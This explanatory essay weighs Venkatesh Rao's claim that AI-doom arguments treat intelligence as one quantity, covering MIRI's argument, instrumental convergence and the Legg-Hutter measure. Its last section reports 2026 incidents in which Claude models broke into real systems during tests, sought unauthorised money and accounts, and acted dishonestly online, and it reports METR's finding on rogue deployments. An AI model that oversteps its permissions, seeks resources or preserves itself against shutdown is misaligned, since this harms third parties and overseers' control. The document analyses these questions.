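# Venkatesh Rao's argument that AI doom treats intelligence as a single quantity

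## Who is Venkatesh Rao, and which argument does he reject?

Venkatesh Rao is an essayist and consultant who writes about technology and organisations. Since at least 2021 he has argued that fears of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, rest on a confusion. He says that people who expect AI to end humanity treat intelligence as a single quantity, imagine it increasing without limit, and then picture a being that has the result. Such a quantity, like height or temperature, is a scalar, which means that a single number can express it and any two things can be ranked by it. Whether intelligence is a scalar and how far the case for AI doom needs it to be one are separate questions, and much of the dispute over Rao's argument comes from confusing them.

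Rao told the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation in evolution*, that he is an aerospace engineer by trade, though he left the field long ago. He became known for Ribbonfarm, a blog he started around 2007 and has since retired. He now writes the newsletter Contraptions, where he was still publishing several essays a month in autumn 2026, many of them on AI.

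Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, developed alongside the rationalist community, a network of writers and researchers that began at about the same time with the blog Overcoming Bias and later built institutions concerned with AI risk. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, says that the two shared many readers, that several rationalists wrote guest posts for him, and that some became friends. In 2014 Scott Alexander, one of the community's best-known bloggers, mapped this part of the internet and labelled Ribbonfarm "postrationalist". The postrationalist area became known as a place for people who had outgrown rationalism or had interests beyond it. Rao calls his rationalist friends "friends with footnotes", meaning that he likes them and mostly leaves the disagreements alone.

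In a Twitter thread of June 2021, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao wrote that he had followed the discussion of general AI for about 15 years and felt a need to restate his doubts every few years, much as he might remind religious relatives that he is not religious. He made his fullest case a year later in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, which explains why he finds fears about such AI nonsensical. The essay names no text by anyone who holds these fears. Rao reconstructs the reasoning himself, in a version he calls generous, so it helps to read the argument first from people who believe it.

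### The argument in five steps

The current statement of the argument is *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation most closely identified with the prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI published it on its own site in February 2025 and on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, that August. Rao's essay dates from 2022, so it cannot be a reply to *The Problem*, but the argument's steps are older than both.

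1. Ability has no ceiling at the human level. Computers have tended to pass people soon after reaching them. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing of the game to beating any human in three days, without seeing a human game. MIRI adds some facts about hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and an engineer can add processors to a machine far more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal to make room for bigger brains.

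2. AI can improve AI, so progress may run away. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, a loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". A fast takeoff, or "foom", is the scenario in which AI improves itself so quickly that it passes human ability before anyone can respond. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay critical of the idea, gives a sharper version: a system goes from the capability of one human to that of human civilisation within days or hours.

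3. A capable system pursues goals. By this MIRI means only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does so on the board. It never eases off out of mercy, and if an opponent blocks one plan it finds another. MIRI argues that a machine able to finish long projects in a world full of surprises must have the same persistence, whether or not it has anything like human desires.

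4. Most goals make resources and survival useful. This is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means.

5. A system with the wrong goals is therefore lethal. Humans need air, water, food and land, and all of these could serve some other purpose. Humans might also switch the system off or build a rival to it. A superintelligence would then have reason to remove them without any hatred, much as builders pay no attention to the crabgrass on a construction site.

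The fourth step has the longest pedigree. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, among other things, unless their makers took care to counteract the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual form. A means is convergent if having it raises an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Survival is the plainest case. For nearly any goal that lies in the future,

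P(goal achieved | agent still running) > P(goal achieved | agent shut down),

so an agent that places no value on its own existence still has a reason to stay in existence. The same reasoning gives it a reason to keep its goals as they are, because a future self with other goals would not work for the present ones. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for suggesting an inner urge. People file tax returns, he pointed out, because so many of their other aims would suffer if they did not, and nobody credits them with a drive to do it.

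The fifth step also needs a reason to expect wrong goals. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend, and MIRI holds that nobody knows how to do it for a superintelligence. Engineers write a learning algorithm that builds the network, and no one can then work out the network's goals by inspecting its internals. MIRI compares the process to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them other desires, such as a taste for sugar. If Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is right, greater intelligence would not by itself correct the goals, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. MIRI also thinks that developers would have to succeed at the first attempt that mattered, since a failure might leave nobody to try again. Its research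 leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon.

### Which dangers Rao accepts and which he denies

Rao accepts that AI can be dangerous. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* he lists dangers that he takes as seriously as anyone: drones and robots that kill more efficiently than guns and missiles, software that misreads X-rays, a faulty update that disables a fleet of Teslas and causes pile-ups, and trading algorithms that lose billions. He puts many complaints about social media in the same class. Some years later, he told Sheffield that swarms of drones could be programmed to attack military bases, and that such drones were already being used in wars. Rao groups these dangers with collapsing bridges and chemical pollution, as hard problems that engineers can handle with the usual methods of managing risk.

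Rao also counts nuclear weapons among the ordinary dangers, though he grants that they could end the world. He separates ordinary fears from what he calls "special" ones by what a person has to believe about the machine, not by the size of the harm. Someone who fears a bad X-ray reading only has to believe that software makes mistakes, while a special fear requires believing that the machine has a "super" version of some human trait. Rao names five candidates: sentience, consciousness, intentionality, self-awareness and general intelligence. He calls these pseudo-traits, terms that refer to something real but are too ill-defined to reason with, and he calls the habit of crediting machines with enlarged versions of them hyperanthropomorphism. He thinks fears that depend on it deserve about as much attention as fear of ghosts or of hell.

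He divides alignment along the same line. Someone who sets a thermostat to 68°F has aligned a very simple intelligence with their own wishes, and Rao readily calls that problem solved. He denies that a different kind of problem arises at the far end of the scale. In the 2021 thread he could therefore write "There is no AI alignment problem" and still treat bias and explainability in deep learning as important, because he had seen nothing in the work on them that went beyond ordinary risk management. In conversation with Sheffield, he adopted a phrase from a paper by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, calling AI a "normal technology" to be approached as people approach vaccines or nuclear power.

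Rao's division is less tidy than it looks, because MIRI's account of goals does not require an inner life. Stockfish is not a thermostat, but we can say it is trying to win without a theory of consciousness. It is hard to say on which side of Rao's line the danger would fall if a far more capable program pursued an aim in the physical world as Stockfish does on the board. Rao thinks the vague word "intention" lets people slide from thermostats to godlike minds. His warning about the word is fair, but it does not settle the cases in between.

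### Whose words these are

The terms "scalar", "foom" and "instrumental convergence" below are a reader's descriptions of what Rao attacks, not his own words. None of them appears in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, in the 2021 thread, or in the entries from 2007 to October 2021 in *Singles*, his own selection of single tweets. This is weak evidence about his casual usage, since Rao posted more than 150,000 tweets in those years and the book that collects them keeps 101 threads and a few hundred single posts.

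The "scalar" part of the description fits fairly well. Rao writes of a "generality" knob, and of people who suppose that turning it far enough takes a machine past a magic threshold. He also mocks the idea that "a self-improving general intelligence will emerge and destroy us", which is close to foom, although the phrase doesn't specify a speed. He doesn't refute instrumental convergence. He says in passing that optimisation theory, including talk of utility functions, is the wrong frame for describing minds, but he doesn't discuss why an agent with almost any goal might seek resources or try to stay switched on.

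Rao objects to more than treating intelligence as a scalar. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whom The New Atlantis quotes at length, says that intelligence "is not a single dimension". He asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and observes that science has no such ranking. Kelly thinks intelligence is many quantities, but Rao doubts that the word names a coherent trait at all. Rao told Sheffield that intelligence is not a "thing" with generality to it, and that IQ testing had fooled people into thinking it was. In *Commodity Intelligence*, he traces the appeal of "general intelligence" to a "costly category error". Someone could accept everything Kelly says and still think that a machine might lead on every dimension, but Rao would ask what trait the machine was leading in.

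### Where the argument needs one quantity

The first two steps rely partly on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity, and the other three rely on it very little. Suppose each system has a score for every task that matters. If machine A scores higher than person B on every task, A is ahead, and no common measure is needed. If A leads on some tasks and B on others, there is no ranking until someone decides how much each task counts. Treating intelligence as a single quantity assumes that a ranking already exists.

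The claim about ceilings doesn't require the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, and it expects weaker systems to show a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", which a single number could not describe. Other versions of the claim do require the assumption. In one, which *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* discusses, all human minds from the village idiot to the genius occupy a narrow band on a long line, and AI may jump from below the band to far above it. The essay dismisses the objection about dimensions as a quibble, because "largeness" has no exact definition either and machines can still be larger than people. This is right about a machine that is bigger in every direction, but it doesn't settle whether a very long, very thin machine is larger than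 a person.

The claim of runaway progress depends most on the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. An AI could keep improving itself with only one skill, AI research, and that skill need not be general. But the doom argument also needs the gains to carry over into weapons, persuasion, biology and other areas. That follows immediately only if all these abilities rise together, as they would if one underlying quantity drove them. Otherwise, someone has to show case by case that the gains carry over.

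Supporters of the argument and people with similar views disagree about how much of it depends on fast takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1*, whose author takes fast takeoff more seriously than most, reported that the great majority of alignment researchers thought it extraordinarily unlikely or already refuted. In the comments under *The Problem* on LessWrong, one critic said that a takeover would look about a third as likely if there were three years of roughly human-level AI before anything wildly superhuman. A defender of the argument replied by comparing AI to a dragon raised by a city. If the dragon will eventually be strong enough to burn the city down, lessons learned on the hatchling must still hold for the adult, whether it grows up in a day or a decade.

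An agent can pursue a goal without intelligence being a single quantity. Stockfish, for example, is good at chess and nothing else. For his purposes, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, though he also writes of "levels" of intelligence and draws it as an axis on a graph. An agent needs only enough of this skill to work out that it will achieve nothing after someone shuts it down. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full skill of this kind in some domains.

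The remaining claim is that the machine would win. MIRI compares the machine, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. One week for everybody else would be about 190 years for them. The only quantities in this comparison are headcount and speed. Each can properly be measured by a single number, and neither requires a new kind of mind. MIRI concedes that such a nation could not invent things ten thousand times faster, because thinking faster does not make experiments run faster, just as a car that was a hundred times faster would not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter.

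## Why does Rao say intelligence cannot simply be turned up?

Rao's first objection is that nobody has defined "general intelligence" well enough to say that one thing has more of it than another. "There are no general intelligences", he wrote in a Twitter thread in February 2021. He quoted the line that June in another thread, which became chapter 75 of the book of his tweets. There he says that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is not "a well-posed concept at all", and that he doesn't believe humans are AGIs either. He compares expecting better and better AI programs to add up to AGI with expecting better and better aeroplanes to turn into a time machine.

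Rao thinks the exact sense in which computers are general misleads people. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. This generality is precise because mathematicians have defined exactly what is computable. Intelligence has no such definition, so Rao calls it invalid to reason from general computation to general intelligence. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he allows that even a salamander's brain might be equivalent to a Turing machine, apart from its finite memory, though it isn't general in any practical way.

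Others had similar doubts about human generality. The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2021) pointed out that any one person can do only a tiny share of the tasks humanity can do collectively, because most interesting skills take years of training. Even on LessWrong, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes humans as "very far from being general intelligences" and questions whether building a general mind and letting it specialise is a good way to get a job done. In an interview on The Gradient Podcast, *Venkatesh Rao*, he described how the meaning of "general" shifts as people start with the modest claim that humans are less specialised than insects and end with something omniscient.

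I think this point about humans helps Rao less than he supposes. If people are not general intelligences, then a species without general intelligence came to dominate the planet, and a machine might not need it either. Some people who worry about AI therefore define AGI by what it can do. *Responding to beyond hyperanthropomorphism* adopts the AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition, which requires human-level performance or better on a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as running a company or writing software. "A wide range" is vague, but we can at least test a machine on any list of tasks we choose.

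Rao also offers a psychological explanation in the June thread. He observes that the people most worried about superintelligence tend to believe that they are the smartest people around, and he suspects that they overrate the cosmic importance of what they are good at. He says it is a bit like someone who is good at 2×2 diagrams, as he is, worrying that somebody will discover "the ultimate world-destroying 2x2". This might explain why the fear appeals to clever people, but it is not evidence about whether the fear is correct. In March 2022, Rao tweeted that the AGI people were wrong about every philosophical question but would "still invent the next era of computing", just as alchemists had invented chemistry while looking for the philosopher's stone.

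### How the fear arises, according to Rao

*Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* turns these remarks into an argument. Rao borrows "philosophical nonsense" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to describe sentences that are easy to read but have no definite meaning, such as "water is triangular". He thinks most popular talk about sentient or superintelligent machines is nonsense of this kind. He compares it to old sea charts that mark where the dragons are. A sailor who trusts the chart packs spears and spells, and the spears may work on sharks, but only by accident. He also compares words like "intelligence" to "dark matter", a name for something that is probably real but that nobody yet understands.

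Rao then sets out what he suspects goes on, mostly unconsciously, in the minds of people who fear AI:

1. A trait such as intelligence makes sense only for an entity that there is "something it is like to be", as there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. People skip this condition and go straight to the trait.
3. They extrapolate the trait from something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a program looks or how many parameters it has.
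4. They convert the count back into the trait, so that looking twice as far ahead means being twice as intelligent.
5. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are growing in parallel.
6. They bundle the results into one imagined being, with an inner life after all, and call it "AGI" or "superintelligence".
7. They predict how this being would behave from its supposed super-traits.
8. They conclude that it poses a unique kind of threat, which calls for a special remedy called "alignment".

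Steps three to five contain Rao's objection to treating intelligence as a dial. Steps one, two and six depend on his views about experience, but someone could reject all of those views and still agree that a count of moves doesn't measure intelligence.

Rao's eight steps fit a certain kind of magazine article better than they fit the arguments of Ngo, Ajeya Cotra or MIRI. *responding to beyond hyperanthropomorphism*, a reply on LessWrong, goes through scenarios that Ngo and Cotra, another AI researcher, published in 2022, and finds no case of anyone turning up an isolated feature as a stand-in for superintelligence. In both scenarios, a company trains a model by rewarding it for doing well on many different tasks, and the model picks up planning and some knowledge of its trainers because these help it earn reward. MIRI does cite AlphaGo Zero, but as evidence that ability at Go doesn't stop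 at the human level, which is true.

Rao calls the shift in the meaning of "intention", from thermostats to godlike minds, a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and later returns to the bold one. Ngo's definition of a goal falls between these extremes. He counts a network as having a goal if it has learned to represent outcomes that go with high reward across a range of tasks. Researchers have found individual neurons in game-playing networks that correspond to outcomes such as capturing the opponent's flag. Such representations are much richer than a thermostat's set point, and they involve no mysterious inner life.

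### Moves ahead and the bus timetable

Rao's main example of a misleading measure of intelligence is how many moves ahead a Go player can think. He accepts that "moves ahead" means something in Go, where the rules are fixed and the board is the whole world, but denies that it means anything in general. He therefore rejects the idea that if you can think two moves ahead, a superintelligence is whatever thinks thirty moves ahead. As a serious counterexample, he says that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead, and that if you can't memorise it, then by this measure it is "smarter" than you.

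One reader replied that if the council digs up the street and diverts the buses, the timetable will be wrong and cannot correct itself. I think this is a good reply. A timetable is a fixed list of moves, while a Go program works out a response to each of its opponent's possible moves, so its thirty moves are thirty layers of a branching tree. The two numbers don't count the same thing. Rao is still right that length of foresight is a poor measure of intelligence, and his example works because it leaves out the ability to adapt. But anyone who wants to put intelligence on a scale can try to measure that ability instead.

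### Legg and Hutter's single number

The best-known attempt to do so came from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They contrast Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, with the chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Then they turn the sentence into a formula:

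Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

- π is the agent. It can be anything that takes the history so far (what it has seen, what it has done and what reward it received) and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
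- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

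The result, Υ, is a single number between 0 and 1 that ranks every possible agent. Even a bus timetable counts as an agent here, because it is a rule, though one that ignores its history. It would do badly wherever adapting helps.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, and Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a usable test is hard to build because no program can compute K exactly.

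A deeper problem is that the "shortest program" depends on the machine it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, and changing that machine can change the weights substantially. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to K. They are right about K, but K is in the exponent of the weight, so ten extra bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

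Eight years later Hutter himself helped to show how much damage this does. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call the measure "entirely subjective". One of their constructions works against any chosen agent. It uses an environment that gives no reward for ever if the agent starts with the action the chosen agent would pick, and full reward for ever if it starts with any other. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine the chosen agent scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. By a similar method Leike and Hutter find machines on which an agent that does nothing scores as close as you like to the maximum.

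The result also affects one commenter's reply to Rao's essay, which argued that a few simple principles, such as Occam's razor and updating probabilities, could handle chess, Mars rovers and novels alike. The commenter offered AIXI as the extreme case. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has unlimited computing power and by design gets the top score on its own reference machine. Yet Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on an unfavourable reference machine can score close to the minimum when measured on another machine. It may start with a very high probability that any departure from some pointless routine leads to zero reward forever, so it never tries anything else and never gets evidence to the contrary.

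Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural and would like a principled way to exclude them, but the one serious attempt they discuss, by Markus Müller in 2010, failed. So the formula produces a single number only after someone chooses the reference machine, and that choice can reverse the ranking. This is good support for Rao's suspicion of the "generality" knob, though it doesn't show that every reasonable choice gives a different answer.

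### A system that is better at everything that matters

The same thing happens with ordinary tests. In an imaginary example that none of these writers uses, three systems take three tests, each marked out of 10, and we average the marks in two ways. The first average gives half the weight to the first test, and the second gives half to the second test.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average with weights ½, ¼, ¼ | Average with weights ¼, ½, ¼ |
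|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5.25 | 6.25 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.25 |

A beats B under the first weighting and loses under the second. C beats A by 1, 7 and 4 marks and B by 6, 1 and 4, so it comes first under any positive weights. If A and B are people and C is a machine, the machine outperforms them both even if intelligence is not a single quantity.

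Leike and Hutter prove a theorem that limits this point. Across all the environments a computer could simulate, no agent can match another everywhere and beat it somewhere, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes every other agent. So no machine can be literally better at everything. The fear of AI has to be about a machine that is better at everything that matters, and someone has to list those things. For the doom argument the list is fairly short: research, engineering, persuasion, strategy and a few more.

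Kevin Kelly thinks C will never exist. He made the case in 2017, five years before Rao's essay, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium. People imagine intelligence as loudness, he writes, with a single decibel scale that rises from small animals to geniuses and beyond. But a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human can do, though its mind is weaker in other ways. Kelly also cites an engineering rule, "You cannot optimize every dimension", to argue that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He adds that no machine today beats an average person at every physical task, two centuries after the industrial revolution.

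Kelly's rule compares general machines with specialised ones, whereas the fear of AI is about how machines compare with people. A phone takes worse pictures than a good camera and is a clumsier calculator than a spreadsheet, but it still does sums and remembers faces in photographs better than its owner. A machine could likewise do worse than a specialist program at every task and still do better than humans at all of them. Kelly's claim is a forecast, though, so evidence can count for or against it. Rao's complaint that the word "intelligence" has no clear meaning is harder to test. Rao's own earlier thinking was closer to Kelly's. In a 2017 thread, he split intelligence into two parts, "boundary" and "interior", and argued that once you are competent enough, what you let in to your attention matters far more than how well you process it. He said, for example, that picking the right poker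 table matters more than skill at poker.

### Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

Even if intelligence is not a single quantity, it could still behave much like one in practice. Psychologists have known for a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Legg and Hutter note that *g* is only a statistical correlation, so it is compatible with intelligence having many dimensions. Someone can have a high *g* and also a special gift for music. Rao dismisses this and in the June thread calls IQ a "really silly foundation" for thinking about AI.

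AI models show a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for common factors in such scores. The largest looked like general capability. The second distinguished models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. This is evidence against the view that AI skills are unrelated. It doesn't establish that the models contain some single thing called intelligence, because newer models usually get more computing power and data, which alone could raise most scores, just as age increases both children's shoe sizes and their vocabularies. The cause may not matter much for the doom argument, as long as the scores keep rising together.

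A model's skills don't all improve together, though. Burnham's second factor means that a model can be strong as an agent and weak in mathematics, so its overall score doesn't determine how good it is at any one skill. The doom argument depends on gains in AI research carrying over to other fields, and a high overall score doesn't guarantee that.

The commenter who brought up AIXI also asked Rao to predict whether a single piece of software could play superhuman chess, drive a car for a million miles without an accident, prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers), and start a billion-dollar company. He complained that Rao never says where the machine's ability would stop. The complaint is fair, because someone can show that "general intelligence" is badly defined without naming any task on that list at which a machine must fail.

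Computers had surpassed people at chess long before the commenter wrote, but they did so with programs like Stockfish that only play chess. It is also getting harder to say what counts as a single program, because a general-purpose model that can run other software could use Stockfish to choose its moves.

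## Does the argument rule out runaway progress or power-seeking AI?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues that a machine would need experience, not a skill, before it could be dangerous in a special way. There would have to be something it is like to be the machine, and its experience would have to give it a firmer hold on reality than ours gives us, in at least one respect such as intelligence.

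### The salamander with a silicon brain

Rao takes the phrase "something it is like to be" from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's writing about bats and shortens it to SIILTBness. The phrase refers to what being a bat is like for the bat, not to what a person would feel in the bat's place. Rao assumes without argument that every animal at least as complex as a salamander has this quality. He doubts that computation alone could produce it, but assumes that it could in order to consider the strongest case for fearing AI.

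He then proposes a thought experiment, the Salamander of Theseus, named after the ship in the old puzzle whose owners replace it plank by plank:

1. Engineers replace a living salamander's neurons, a few at a time, with silicon circuits that do the same job. In the end the whole brain is silicon.
2. They also build a second robot salamander from scratch, with the same kind of silicon brain.
3. The two robots behave in much the same way. Does either of them experience anything?

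Perhaps neither has experience, or both do, or only the one that used to be alive does. Rao finds none of these answers obviously true. He can't think of a good reason why experience must disappear during the replacement, or why it can't, so he accepts that a computer might have it. He uses a salamander because salamanders aren't clever, and he thinks experience has little or nothing to do with intelligence.

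But if an animal with little intelligence can have experience, a very capable machine might have none. The thought experiment gives no reason to think such a machine would be harmless.

### Why Rao thought internet text could not produce a self

Rao then asks where experience comes from. A newborn baby lives in what William James called a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Within a few years the child has a sense of self, believes there is a world outside it, can assign perceptions to one or the other, and recognises that other people have minds. Rao calls experience with this structure "worldlike". He thinks children develop it because the world has a structure for them to discover. For example, people can handle nearby things, see more distant things shift as they walk, and see the night sky only as a flat surface.

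Rao names two features that would help a machine experience a world. Situatedness means that the machine occupies a particular place and time, with a boundary between it and everything else. Embodiment means that it is made of matter that it cares about and perhaps tries to preserve or enlarge. Robots can have both. GPT-3, the language model he had in mind in 2022, had neither, and he argued that its training data was a further obstacle. He called the internet a junk-heap of recorded sensations and text that "isn't about anything" in the way that a baby's field of vision is about the world. He thought a model trained on it might, at best, have something like a dream. It might still be dangerous, in his view, but only in the way that a psychotic stranger with a brick is.

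This is the weakest step in the argument. The internet as a whole has no point of view, but much of what people write there is about the world. A thousand descriptions of the same city agree about where the river is, and a program that has to predict the next description does better if it has learned the river's location. A reader also pointed out that the internet is full of webcams, seismographs and telescopes. In *Text is All You Need*, Rao later took a more generous view of what text could produce.

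Rao had already conceded more in the 2022 essay, where he allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, because it learned by playing and its games gave it a small but orderly world. AlphaGo Zero has no body and no meaningful location. So on Rao's account, a machine doesn't need a body, and a sufficiently structured training process might be enough. AI companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, observes the result and receives a reward. In this respect, such a model resembles AlphaGo Zero more than it resembles GPT-3.

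Rao thinks that anyone who wants a truly frightening AI should start with orderly sensory data, wait for a self to form and then scale it up. If that worked, he says, there might be a real alignment problem. He puts the chance at "about the same as discovering that ghosts are real", but doesn't derive this estimate from anything.

### Would nobody build it, or would it be harmless?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, took up the concession about robots. Suppose that a robot body really is the way to get an AI that can make plans, recover when they fail and invent new technology. Byrnes asked which of these Rao believed:

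- Nobody will ever build such an AI.
- It won't want to crush humanity.
- It won't be able to.

Byrnes rejected all three. He wrote that "never" is a very long time and that nobody has solved alignment. He expected engineers to eventually run something like the algorithms in the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies. He thought that needing a body wouldn't prevent the copying, because the copies could have virtual bodies in a simulation.

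Rao replied that his own route to a dangerous AI was full of massively unlikely developments, though he agreed that forever is a long time. By late 2026, even people who expect slow progress thought capable robots were close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

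Rao's main answer was that an AI with full experience would "automatically" have other properties that made alignment an ordinary engineering problem, like "aligning" with sharks or with the virus that causes COVID-19. He didn't say what these properties were, and it isn't obvious why having a self and a body would make a machine easier to control. The virus is a strange choice for a reassuring comparison, since it killed millions of people. An AI might also be able to read the plans for controlling it, which a shark or a virus can't do.

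The point-by-point reply to Rao on LessWrong also questioned what "ordinary engineering" covers. Bridges mostly fall down one at a time, and people have long experience with faulty steering. The reply's author, who had worked in financial markets for 18 years, thought trading algorithms were the closest of Rao's examples to AI. They are connected to one another and opaque even to the managers responsible for them, and when they fail, the losses spread to people who never traded. Engineers also usually get to learn from a failure and try again. As another critic told Rao, humanity survives a nuclear meltdown and can then change how it builds reactors, but people could not simply write an incident report after losing most of the world's computers.

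### Does a machine need experience to seek power?

Rao might still be right that the machine wouldn't want anything. He never takes up instrumental convergence directly, but he attacks the theory that people often use to state it. In that theory, an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome), summed over all outcomes.

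U is also a scalar, but it measures how much the agent values an outcome, not how intelligent the agent is. Rao says that optimisation theory and its generalisations to preference orderings are a nonsensical frame for describing beings that have experience, but he defers the explanation in a footnote.

Rao disputes the premise that an agent has stable goals which a theorist can write down and reason from. Even if Rao is right that no person has a utility function, instrumental convergence doesn't require one. It requires only that an agent tends towards some results over others and can see what would prevent them. For example, a woman who can't say whether she would rather write a novel or raise a family still needs to eat, because she can do neither if she starves.

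Utility functions do affect how far the agent would go. An agent that maximises something will do almost anything to raise its chance of success slightly, while one with loose and changeable aims might prefer to keep running but not fight for it. If Rao could show that capable minds never resemble maximisers, he would have a good argument against the relentless machine in MIRI's account.

But Rao's objection to utility functions applies only to beings with experience. Optimisation theory describes Stockfish well, and Rao accepts that it makes sense to say a thermostat has a simple kind of intention. So the objection doesn't apply to a powerful AI that has no experience. If the AI does have experience, he needs the explanation he put off.

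Rao and Bostrom also disagree about where self-preservation comes from. Rao includes it in his definition of embodiment, so a machine protects itself because it has a body it cares about. Bostrom derives it from having a goal, which a program in a data centre could have without a body or feelings.

### Agents without bodies in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model, Claude Mythos 5, looked for another approach when its first attempts failed, and tried to get money and accounts that the testers hadn't given it.

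That is a small example of seeking resources because a task seems to require them, rather than to gain power. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal anything. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, the opposite of what one would expect if they had a strong drive to keep going. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

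Part of this fits Rao's 2022 essay, in which he said that a model trained on the internet would live in something like a dream. Anthropic concluded that its models were biased towards believing that the real internet was a simulation, and one of them decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. But Rao expected such a system to be incompetent as well as confused, and these models got into the systems they attacked. Confusion also doesn't fully explain the attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

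A separate case is harder to attribute to confusion about the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In its October assessment, Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Earlier in the year, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it. This finding is about what the agents could have done, and it is limited to minimal deployments.

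None of this shows whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, reran parts of the transcripts and examined activity inside the networks. Those methods can reveal what a model did and what it represented, but a model that felt nothing could have left the same traces as one that felt something throughout. METR's use of "motive" needn't imply a feeling either. The incidents do show that a system without a body can pursue an aim in the real world for many hours, and that people can discover this without first determining whether the system has experiences.

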